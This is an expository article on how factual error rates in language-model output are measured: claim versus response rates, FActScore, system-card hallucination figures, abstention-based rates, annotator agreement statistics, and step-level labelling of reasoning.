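Faults cluster partly because a model that gets one thing wrong often builds on it, and partly because some prompts are harder than others. If half the prompts never produce a fault and the other half produce one in 4% of claims, the overall claim rate is still 2%, but the response rate falls from 33% to 28%. For a given average number of claims, the response rate is also lower when responses vary in length.

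In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) measured both rates in 678 responses that Anthropic's Claude gave while building a 21,000-line program. A language model split the responses into 9,967 components, roughly equivalent to claims. Leith kept the 6,818 in concluding paragraphs, bold takeaways and summary tables, which a reader would probably notice most. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 3,900 of these against the code and the session records. In one faulty component, Claude stated that certain functions were "called millions of times", although it had counted the calls half a minute earlier and found 296,681 for the busiest function.

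Both judges marked about 6% of the "checkable-fact" components as faulty. These state one fact, such as how many tests passed. Explanations of how existing code works, and diagnoses of what caused a problem, were faulty about 10% of the time. Across the three kinds, 6.6% of components were faulty. But Claude marked at least one component as faulty in 23.0% of responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 21.6%.

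This is a little less than we would expect if faults occurred independently. If all 678 responses were counted, they averaged 4.7 scored components each, and the formula gives about 27%. Clustered faults and unequal response lengths could each explain the difference.

The response rate also depends on how much of each response somebody checks. Checking a random half of the claims gives a fair estimate of the claim rate but makes the response rate too low, because a response whose only fault is in the unchecked half is counted as faultless. Leith set aside 3,149 components as less prominent and sampled from the rest, so the share of these responses with at least one fault is probably above 23%.

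The fault rate for Leith's fourth kind of component, proposals for changing the code, depends heavily on the denominator. Claude as judge scored 712 proposals and counted 79.4% as accurate, which gives a fault rate of 20.6%. But 107 of the "inaccurate" ones were proposals that the user had decided not to adopt, possibly because of cost or risk. Without them, 40 of 605 proposals were faulty, a rate of 6.6%. Including proposals raises the response rate to 29.5%, and some of that increase presumably comes from proposals with nothing wrong with them.

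Model judges gave these verdicts, so the rates aren't quite comparable with hand-marked ones. One person checked 400 of the verdicts, half reporting a deficiency and half reporting none, and agreed with 98.2% of those on checkable facts and 93.3% of those on proposals. This agreement is reassuring, but it reflects one person's opinion about one software project.

### FActScore

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known claim-level score. For a response *y*,

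*f*(*y*) = claims in *y* that the reference source supports ÷ all claims in *y*.

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. If the model declines to answer, there are no claims to divide by, so the average excludes that prompt. The lighthouse response would score 17/20, or 85%, if the source supported all its true claims.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind this definition:

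1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
2. Every claim is equally important.
3. Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come fairly close to meeting the assumptions, with some exceptions. One biography called the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer. He isn't known as one, but he did produce a music video, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the statement was faulty. Wikipedia also gave two different years for when Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. The second assumption is the least realistic, since it treats a wrong profession and a wrong middle name as equal errors.

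Min and colleagues chose the 183 subjects by sorting people into five levels of prominence on Wikipedia and four regional groups, then sampling evenly across the 20 combinations. Obscure people therefore probably make up a much larger share of the sample than of ordinary users' questions. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure, so its overall score of 58% is an average that depends on this mix. A sample of famous people would have given a much higher score.

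InstructGPT generated a draft list of claims for each biography, and annotators revised it, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other annotators, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, labelled each claim supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two people labelled the same claims for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with web search. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to claims that were genuinely debatable and 21% to annotators' mistakes.

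The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. It is tempting to subtract from 100% and conclude that 28.5% of PerplexityAI's claims were faulty, but annotators marked far fewer than that as unsupported. The published breakdown for PerplexityAI is 64.9% supported, 11.1% not supported, 14.8% irrelevant and 9.3% for prompts it declined to answer. It answered 90.7% of prompts, so the share of unsupported claims in its answers is 11.1/90.7, or 12.2%. The rest of the 28.5% was irrelevant material. The same calculation for all three systems gives:

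| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| 100% minus FActScore | 57.5% | 41.7% | 28.5% |
| Claims marked not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Claims marked irrelevant | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

PerplexityAI's fault rate was about half of InstructGPT's when calculated as 100% minus the score, but a little over a quarter of it when calculated from unsupported claims.

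Annotators used "irrelevant" for two kinds of claim. The first kind depended on an earlier unsupported claim. For example, a biography of Ylona Garcia says she appeared in a particular television programme. Wikipedia doesn't support this, so the further claim that the programme is a TV show is irrelevant. The second kind was off-topic, as when a biography of John Estes described an actor called William Estes. PerplexityAI often copied search results whether or not they were relevant, and 24.7% of its biographies had off-topic sentences, against 0.5% for InstructGPT and 1.3% for ChatGPT. A fault rate based only on "not supported" labels leaves out both kinds. This matters little for the TV-show claim, which is hardly a second fault, but describing the wrong man is a serious failure.

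Not every unsupported claim is false. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI. Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them, each in a single sentence. Annotators had judged another 7 from the whole page, often because it didn't mention something that it should have mentioned if true. Five were subjective, 3 were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and in the last case Wikipedia was wrong. Min and colleagues also searched the wider web for support for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about little-known people, and found it for 3.

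FActScore also ignores how much a response contains. A biography that consists of one true claim scores 100%. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, use a measure that corrects for this. Let *S* be the number of supported claims, *P* the supported share, and *K* the number of supported claims that a full response should have. Then

recall = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1, and F1@K = 2 × *P* × recall ÷ (*P* + recall).

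With *K* = 20, the lighthouse response has *P* = 0.85 and recall 0.85, so it scores 0.85. The one-claim biography has *P* = 1 but recall 0.05, so it scores about 0.10. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims. This method stops a model from getting a high score by writing almost nothing, although the result is no longer a fault rate and depends on a fairly arbitrary choice of *K*.

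Automatic versions of FActScore also give different percentages depending on the programs they use. Lage and Ostermann compared three combinations of programs for splitting text into claims and checking them, using biographies written by the same ten models. GPT-4 scored 73.1% with one combination, 59.9% with another and 50.1% with the third, so its apparent share of unsupported claims ranged from 27% to 50%. The order of the models hardly changed, except that ChatGPT came just ahead of GPT-4 with the second combination. When models are this far apart (the worst scored between 9% and 17%), an automatic score can rank them well even if its percentages are inaccurate.

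### OpenAI's claim and response figures

OpenAI has published both claim and response rates in its system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany its new models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the claim rate is the percentage of factual claims with a minor *or* major error. The response rate is the percentage of responses with at least one *major* error. The prompts represent ordinary ChatGPT use, with web browsing switched on. The values appear in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

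| Model | Faulty claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A response from gpt-5-thinking has about 7.5 claims, so if 4.5% of claims are independently faulty, about 29% of responses should contain a fault. The 4.8% reported in the first row is much lower, probably because it excludes minor errors, though faults clustering in the same responses may also contribute. The share of responses with *any* error must be at least 4.8% and could be several times higher.

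A language model with web access graded the responses. People who independently judged claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements, found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, and took this as grounds for trusting it. That may be right, but the 75% is hard to interpret. The grader flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims. For people to disagree with it on 25% of a random sample, at least 12% of the claims would have to be ones that the grader accepted and people rejected, which doesn't fit well with the grader catching more errors. The sample may have contained an unusual number of disputed claims. If so, the 75% is weak evidence of how often people and the grader agree on ordinary claims.

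OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on prompts from FActScore, using o3 to list the claims and then check them in batches of ten. According to Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores*, 1.0% of GPT-5's claims on these prompts were faulty, compared with 5.7% of o3's. In 2023, annotators marked 32% of ChatGPT's claims as unsupported. The checking methods differ, and a grader that can search the whole web will accept some true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, but that can explain only a small part of the drop.

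Later cards are harder to compare with earlier ones. Aigazine, a website that summarised the GPT-5.2 card, reports that 0.8% of that model's claims were faulty and 5.8% of its responses had a major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, it reports 1.1% and 7.3%. In the original card, gpt-5-thinking had 4.5% and 4.8%, so its claim rate fell by three quarters between the two reports while its response rate rose by half. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain this, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or how it extracted claims.

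For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched to conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. If this means that the share of claims that are faulty fell by 23%, and if faulty responses contain as many faulty claims on average as before, then by the formula *np* ÷ *m*, claims per response rose by about 26% (0.97 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.26). Readers who need a whole response free of errors would therefore see almost no improvement, even though single facts are clearly more reliable.

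The next card describes a response rate for GPT-5.6 Sol but no claim rate. OpenAI also measures how often the model repeats the specific error that the user had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures and warns that error rates on these prompts should be much higher than in normal use.

The launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI then changed these figures to 2% and 9.4%, and later changed them back. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as Astra's rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items. Without the unit and the type of prompt,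 readers cannot tell whether Astra's 4.2% is better or worse than GPT-5's 4.5% of claims or 4.8% of responses.

### Dividing by the questions a model gets wrong

Tests with short factual questions have one more complication, because a model can decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* distinguishes three outcomes: a correct answer, an error and an abstention. Call their shares *C*, *E* and *A*, which add up to 100%. There are then three reasonable fault rates:

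- *E*, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly
- *E* ÷ (*C* + *E*), the share of its attempted answers that are wrong
- *E* ÷ (*E* + *A*), the share of questions without a correct answer on which it guessed

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the third for its AA-Omniscience test and calls it the "hallucination rate". In November 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, a rate of 59%. This means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers were wrong.

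The distinction can be large. karozieminski, a Substack writer, discusses the earlier GPT-5.5, which had a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57%. It therefore missed 43% of the questions, and wrong answers made up 86% of those, or 37% of all questions. The next table adds two models from the SimpleQA test in the GPT-5 card, where OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for the share of *all* questions:

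| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong ÷ all | Wrong ÷ attempted | Wrong ÷ not correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| OpenAI o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The two small models give about the same number of correct answers, but o4-mini almost never abstains and gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. All three rates are better for gpt-5-thinking-mini, though by very different margins.

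The rates can also rank models differently. Suppose one model answers 50% of questions correctly, gets 20% wrong and abstains on 30%. Its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's formula is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. A second model answers 80% correctly, gets 15% wrong and abstains on 5%, for a rate of 15/(15 + 5), or 75%. The second model gives fewer wrong answers and more right ones, yet its hallucination rate is nearly twice as high. The formula is a good measure of how willing a model is to guess when it doesn't know, but finding how often its answers are wrong requires dividing by the number of answers it attempted.

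## How closely do annotators agree on factual faults?

Two annotators can report the same fault rate while disagreeing about which claims are faulty. If each marks 50 of the same 1,000 claims, both report 5%, whether they chose the same 50 or had none in common. To check agreement, researchers have two or more people mark some of the same text and measure how well the marks match.

### Measuring agreement

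Suppose that 30 of the 50 marks are the same:

| | B marks it faulty | B leaves it unmarked | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A marks it faulty | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A leaves it unmarked | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of claims that both annotators treated alike, here (30 + 930) ÷ 1,000, or 96%. Most of it comes from the 930 claims that neither marked. When faults are this rare, raw agreement is high even if the annotators do their job badly. Two people who each picked 50 claims at random would both mark a given claim with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree on 90.5% of claims by chance. Someone who marked nothing would agree with either annotator on 95%.

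*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.58.

The annotators agreed on 96% of the claims, which is 58% of the way from chance to perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.58). If each had marked half of the claims as faulty, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 96% would have given a kappa of 0.92. The 90% raw agreement on ChatGPT's claims in the FActScore study therefore shows more agreement beyond chance than 90% would here, because about four in ten of those claims got a label other than "supported".

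*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − (0.04 ÷ 0.095) = 0.58.

With two annotators, alpha is usually close to kappa, but it also works with more than two annotators and with numbers as well as labels. For counts of faults, the usual version squares the differences, so a disagreement between 1 fault and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2.

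Alpha depends on the material as well as the annotators, so it is hard to defend a fixed threshold such as 0.667, which researchers often treat as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared different people's judgements of the same translations. In one large test set, alpha for overall quality scores was below 0.667 for nearly all language pairs, but above 0.90 for English to Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations for that pair were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and annotators had been told to score them zero. The high alpha mostly reflects agreement on this one easy decision, which annotators made repeatedly.

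*F1* ignores everything that both annotators left unmarked. Let *P* be the share of A's marks that B also made, and *R* the share of B's marks that A also made. Then

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

In the example, both shares are 30/50, so agreement on the marked claims is 60%. F1 does not correct for chance, but this matters less because two people marking rare faults at random would seldom mark the same claim.

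When annotators highlight spans, F1 also depends on what counts as the same mark. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) gives the example of one annotator highlighting "5000 mAh" in a description of a phone and another highlighting "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". F1 for this pair is 0 if spans must match exactly and 1 if any overlap is enough. If F1 counts characters, the spans have 8 and 15 characters and share 8, so F1 is 2 × 8 ÷ (8 + 15), or 0.70.

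### Is there any fault?

Agreement is usually highest when annotators only judge whether a response contains a fault and have a clear standard to judge it by. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, designed the ReaLMistake dataset for this kind of judgement, using 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against a document, and deciding whether a question has an answer. The researchers picked tasks that leave little room for opinion and removed 3.8% of cases, including those where the verdict was still subjective. The annotators were fourteen faculty members and graduate students. One labelled each response and another verified the label, which took about six minutes per case.

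Kamoi and colleagues then tested three annotators on 210 of the responses. Measured against the dataset's labels, their average F1 was 95.7 out of 100. That is very good, but calling every response faulty would have scored between 77 and 90, because between 62% and 81% of the responses in each group were faulty. The annotators scored higher on responses from Llama 2, the weaker model (98 to 100), than on those from GPT-4 (90 to 95.5). On GPT-4's maths problems they raised no false alarms but missed 18% of the faulty responses.

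Other studies that gave annotators a clear standard had similar results. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators compared responses with verified answers and shared evidence, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), two native speakers of each language saw an original text next to an edited version and decided whether the edit had introduced a fault and, if so, what kind. Their average kappa was 0.83. Showing both versions makes the job much easier, since annotators don't have to search for the suspicious words.

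Annotators can disagree even about whether a long text contains any errors. Almaghout and colleagues also measured how well annotators agreed on which translated passages had no errors, and F1 was only 0.10, 0.18 and 0.47 in their three test sets. Professional translators' errors include awkward phrasing and punctuation, and a good translation several paragraphs long nearly always contains something that one reader would mark and another would let pass. Annotators could easily disagree in the same way about a long chatbot response if the guidelines count every small inaccuracy.

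### Where is the fault, and what kind is it?

Agreement drops when annotators have to find the faulty words. In *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), two freelance fact-checkers corrected eight language models' summaries of news articles, doctor-patient conversations and Reddit posts. They accepted or rejected corrections suggested by a program called GenAudit, then fixed any remaining faults with as few changes as possible. Both worked on the same 232 summaries (989 sentences), and kappa for the words they removed or replaced was 0.63.

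About 4% of the words in the study's summaries were faulty. If each annotator changed 4% of the words, a kappa of 0.63 means that about 64% of the words one annotator changed were also changed by the other. They might have agreed less without the program, because it had already highlighted about 40% of the faulty words for both of them, nearly always correctly.

Comparisons across studies are rough because the texts, annotators and measures all differ. Better evidence comes from studies that put several questions to the same people about the same texts:

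- *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) is a collection of Arabic questions and answers in which experts labelled faults and reviewers then checked the labels.
- Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent marked texts that small and large models had written from structured data such as weather records and hockey results. Three researchers on the project each marked 240 texts.
- Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd workers to mark one-line hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer ones. Two workers marked each of 496 descriptions.
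- Almaghout and colleagues compared three rounds of marks on English–German and Chinese–English translations.

| Study | What the annotators had to agree on | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Whether there is a fault | κ = 0.92 |
| | Its broad type | κ = 0.86 |
| | Its detailed type | κ = 0.80 |
| Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent | How many faults each text has | α = 0.58 |
| | Which words are faulty, and the type | α = 0.37 |
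| Schmidtová and colleagues | Overlapping spans | F1 = 0.28–0.34 |
| | Overlapping spans of the same type | F1 = 0.11–0.20 |
| Almaghout and colleagues | Overlapping spans | F1 = 0.51 |
| | Overlapping spans, both "major" | F1 = 0.45 |
| | Overlapping spans, both "minor" | F1 = 0.33 |

In all four studies, agreement falls as the question gets more specific. The Arabic figures are much higher than the others, at least partly because the reviewers were checking existing labels, and it is easier to approve someone else's label than to assign the same one independently.

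The translation figure of 0.51 is the highest from the three test sets. F1 for overlapping spans was 0.45 on a second set and 0.36 on a third, which covered 70 language pairs. Annotators agreed least on rare or stylistic errors. On the first set, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward phrasing and zero for the wrong level of formality.

The annotators in the data-to-text study were three researchers with long experience of the task, but their agreement on "misleading" text was close to zero. Alpha was 0.02 for words and 0.03 for the number of faults per text. Liang and colleagues also found low agreement on paltering and similar faults.

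The same three annotators agreed well about which systems made more errors. When Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent averaged the number of faults for each system, alpha rose to 0.90. Averaging cancelled out some of the annotators' differences, and the systems were also very far apart. On hockey summaries, the best averaged 0.22 faults per text and the worst 4.47. Annotators who disagree about many individual words can still rank systems this different. If two systems had 0.9 and 1.0 faults per text, agreement on their order would probably be much weaker. Averaging didn't help for "misleading" text, where alpha was −0.07, slightly worse than chance.

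### Scarecrow: ten annotators per paragraph

Most studies use two or three annotators, which makes it hard to tell whether a fault that only one person marked is real. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) used ten. Its project, Scarecrow, collected marks on 1,308 paragraphs of news-style text, most written by GPT-3 and older models and the rest by people. Crowd workers first took a paid training course and had to score at least 90 out of 100 on its test. They then highlighted ten types of problem, including bad maths, self-contradiction and "encyclopedic" errors, which are claims the annotator knew to be wrong.

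In pilot studies, each annotator had only a low to moderate chance of noticing any given error, but most of the errors they marked were real. Dou and colleagues therefore advise relying on annotators' combined marks. To test whether individual annotators are precise but miss errors, they compared the words one annotator marked with the combined marks of the other nine. For text that strayed from the prompt, 88% of the words one annotator marked were also marked by at least one other, but that annotator had marked only 31% of the words the others marked. For bad maths, the figures were 72% and 14%.

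The second figures are low partly because of the method, since nine people together will nearly always mark more words than one person does. Some of the first figures are low too. Of the words that one annotator marked as encyclopedic errors, only 22% were marked the same way by anyone else, and for violations of common sense the share was 17%. The unmatched marks could be false alarms or real faults that only one of ten people recognised, and the overlap figures don't show which.

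If Dou and colleagues are right that annotators often miss real faults, a majority vote is a poor way to combine the marks. Suppose each of ten annotators notices a real fault with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that at least six notice it is about 5%, so a majority vote would discard nearly all real faults. Requiring two marks would keep 85% of them, and accepting any single mark would keep 97%. But if each annotator also wrongly marks 1% of sound claims, again independently, accepting any single mark would count nearly 10% of sound claims as faulty.

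Scarecrow also shows why it matters how researchers calculate alpha. For encyclopedic errors, alpha was 0.98, which suggests almost perfect agreement. But only 12% of the words that at least one annotator marked as this type of error were also marked by a second. (In the example with 1,000 claims, the same calculation gives 30/70, or 43%.) Dou and colleagues calculated alpha for each paragraph and then averaged the results, so the many paragraphs in which nobody marked such an error probably counted as perfect agreement. Calculated over the whole dataset, alpha could not have been above about 0.58, even if all ten annotators had marked every word in that 12%. Dou and colleagues say that alpha may be deceptively high for rare types, which is why they published the second measure.

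### Which disagreements distort the fault rate?

The marks alone often don't show why annotators disagreed. In an example from *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), three of four annotators highlighted "multilingual BERT", the name of a language model, as an unsupported claim, probably because the citation after it covered only another model. The fourth marked nothing, perhaps because they overlooked the problem or thought such a well-known model needs no citation.

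Why annotators disagree matters for the fault rate. Some disagreements only add noise, which shrinks as researchers check more text. Others bias the rate up or down, and checking more text doesn't remove that bias.

If annotators highlight the same faults, disagreement over where a span starts and ends affects the share of faulty words but not the share of faulty claims or responses. *MisSpans* (2026), a study of fake news, found much higher agreement when spans only had to overlap than when they had to match exactly. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, annotators also agreed more closely on the span once they agreed that a fault was present. Both results suggest that many boundary disagreements concern the same fault.

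In *MockConf* (2025), a study of student interpreters, annotators labelled spans of translated speech, and one annotator's spans were nearly twice as long as the others'. If an annotator with this habit marked all of one model's responses and a colleague marked all of another's, the first model's share of faulty words could look nearly twice as high for that reason alone. Giving each annotator a random mix of both models' responses would make the comparison fair, though the percentages would still depend on how much text annotators tend to highlight. Such differences can be large. Highlights from Huang and Lane's detector overlapped 75% of the human-marked spans, but those that were too long had 23 extra words on average.

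The measured fault rate can be too high or too low depending on what evidence annotators use. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that their crowd workers marked true statements as faults when they couldn't quickly find the relevant passage in a long hotel description, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function, which would raise the fault rate. Scarecrow's annotators were told not to look facts up, so they could mark an encyclopedic error only if they already knew the truth, which lowers the rate. Checking more paragraphs in the same way would not fix either problem.

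Vague guidelines can affect how faults are classified without changing the total. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024), three people marked errors in 60 short texts about elections. They usually chose the same word but often disagreed about whether it was a wrong word, a misleading context or an unsupported addition. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.62 for the error type. The researchers thought the definitions of "context" and "addition" were too similar and planned to simplify them. Confusing the two distorts the percentage of "context" errors but not the overall error rate. If the guidelines don't make clear whether something is a fault at all, the total also depends on how strict the annotators are.

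Annotators seldom miss faults exactly as often as they raise false alarms, so their slips bias the fault rate as well as adding noise. Krishna and colleagues planted faults in summaries and gave four people three minutes to check each one. They found 62% of the faulty words without GenAudit's help and 79% with it. Missed faults like these make the fault rate too low.

In the hotel study, crowd workers marked a fault in 42% of the descriptions, but the true figure is probably a good deal lower. Experts reviewed 60 of the highlighted spans and found nothing wrong in 32. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, despite a bonus for passing. Schmidtová and colleagues, who had spent almost £800, concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long source texts and potentially subjective judgements.

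Careful annotators with the same evidence and clear instructions can still disagree when a case is truly ambiguous. In an example from FaithBench, a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes is described as "almost 3 hours", which some readers will accept and others won't. A strict group will report a higher fault rate than a lenient one, and there may be no fact about which rate is correct.

Kappa doesn't separate bias from noise. In the example with 1,000 claims, the two annotators disagree about 40 claims, yet both report a fault rate of 5%. Suppose instead that A marks 50 claims and B marks only 30, all of them among A's 50. Kappa rises from 0.58 to 0.74, even though the annotators now disagree about the fault rate that the study will publish, with A reporting 5% and B reporting 3%. A study should therefore report each annotator's fault rate next to the kappa. Even this won't reveal a bias that all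 the annotators share, such as a tendency to miss the same subtle faults.

### Settling disagreements or reporting them

Researchers usually assume that each claim has a correct label, so they treat disagreement between annotators as error and resolve it to produce one set of labels and one fault rate. Thomson and Reiter settled disagreements about their basketball reports by majority vote. The annotators for *Halluverse-M^3* discussed each disputed case until they agreed, and those for *HalluTruthQA-4K* sent disputes back to an expert in the subject.

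That percentage depends on the rule. For the same 1,000 claims:

| Rule | Claims counted as faulty | Fault rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both annotators marked it | 30 | 3% |
| Average of the two annotators' counts | 50 | 5% |
| At least one annotator marked it | 70 | 7% |
| A third person decides the 40 disputed claims | 30 to 70 | 3% to 7% |

Adjudication works well when an annotator has overlooked an error, such as a wrong date, because a colleague can point it out. It works less well for ambiguous claims, where the final label may depend on who argued harder or which expert made the final decision. The published fault rate then looks more certain than it is, and another team following the same instructions could get a different one.

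Researchers can also treat disagreement between annotators as information about the text. Schmidtová and colleagues did this with data from an earlier study in which 30 people judged each of 120 hotel descriptions. After discarding judgements from people who failed an attention check, they had 19 to 22 per description. They then recorded the percentage of people who found a fault in each description, rather than settling the differences. A yes-or-no label would lose the difference between a description that 90% of readers object to and one that 30% object to.

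Averaging these percentages over all the descriptions gives a different kind of fault rate, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator will find a fault in a randomly chosen description. This rate is useful for studying how readers will react, but it is a poor measure of factual accuracy if most annotators miss most faults. If every annotator notices 30% of the real faults and raises no false alarms, the average will be 30% of the true rate, however many annotators the researchers hire.

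Kamoi and colleagues excluded ambiguous cases from ReaLMistake, but suggest that future work could include them by averaging scores from several annotators. They note that this would cost more, that the annotators would have to represent the range of opinion among ordinary people, and that researchers would need a way to compare a program's yes-or-no verdicts with graded scores.

The two views can be combined, because they suit different disagreements. Researchers can first let annotators correct slips and share evidence, then report whatever they still dispute. Suppose discussion settles 30 of the 40 disputed claims in the example, 20 as faulty and 10 as sound, and leaves 10 in dispute. Both annotators had marked another 30 claims as faulty from the start, so they now agree that 50 are faulty. The study can then report that 5% of claims are faulty and another 1% are disputed. Readers can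 use the 5% figure, or 6% if they take a strict view and count the disputed claims as faulty.

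## How are faults in step-by-step reasoning marked?

Annotators can check the facts in a biography in almost any order, but the steps of an argument depend on each other. A step can be true without following from the earlier steps, like the conclusion in the earlier example that the platypus lays eggs. It can also follow from an earlier step that was false. Or a step can be missing, as when a proof that *n*² + *n* is always even checks only even values of *n*. Every sentence in that proof may be right, which leaves the annotator nothing to highlight. The model may also write a step and later withdraw it with "wait, that's wrong".

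### One wrong step in twenty

Suppose a model takes 20 steps to work out the cost of tiling a floor. In step 1, it states that the room is 6 metres by 4. In step 2, it multiplies these and gets 28 square metres instead of 24. In steps 3 to 20, it works out the tiles, adhesive, labour and tax with no new mistakes, but every step uses the wrong area or a figure that depends on it.

| What the annotator counts | Faulty steps | Fault rate |
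| --- | --- | --- |
| Only steps that introduce a mistake | Step 2 | 1/20 = 5% |
| Those steps and everything that rests on them (the propagation rule) | Steps 2 to 20 | 19/20 = 95% |
| The first fault, and then stops (the first-error rule) | Step 2; nobody judges steps 3 to 20 | Undefined |

The 5% measures how often the model slipped, and the 95% measures how much of its text is unusable. Under the first-error rule, dividing one fault by the two steps examined would give 50%, but this figure depends only on where the fault is. A first slip in step 10 would give 10%.

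Now suppose that the model corrects the area to 24 in step 11 and redoes the costs correctly in the remaining steps. The propagation rule then gives 9 faulty steps (2 to 10), or 45%. Counting only new mistakes still gives 5%. A retraction rule, which doesn't count faults that the model later corrects, gives 0%, but an annotator who stops at step 2 won't see the correction.

### Stopping at the first fault

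Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the first-error rule for most of PRM800K, a very large set of step labels from OpenAI. They wanted to train a reward model, a program that scores each step of a solution. The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 working on competition maths problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. They gave each step one of three labels:

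- *Positive* steps are correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and they make progress towards the solution.
- *Neutral* steps meet the same standard but make no progress.
- *Negative* covers everything else.

A correct step is still labelled negative if it skips a long calculation, because a reader can't easily verify it. When scoring whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues tried counting neutral steps as sound and as faulty. A fault rate based on these labels would also depend on how neutral steps are counted.

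To qualify, annotators labelled 30 test questions and had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. They then did the main labelling in ten rounds, each with 10 to 20 more test problems mixed in, and the researchers removed annotators whose quality dropped too low.

At first, annotators labelled several alternative versions of each step and spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. About 95% of the labels come from a later method, in which annotators read one complete solution and stopped at the first step they labelled negative. This suited the researchers' purpose, because one mistake shows that a solution is wrong. The final training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

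Lightman and colleagues report that 73% of GPT-4's steps were correct. Most of the other 27% were presumably neutral rather than wrong, because an annotator who stops at the first negative step can give only one negative label per solution, or about one label in eleven. The solutions were also atypical, since the researchers mostly chose ones with wrong final answers that their reward model had rated highly.

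*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) records only the position of the earliest wrong step in each solution, or −1 if there is none. Its 3,400 solutions came from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families, working on problems that ranged from grade-school to Olympiad level.

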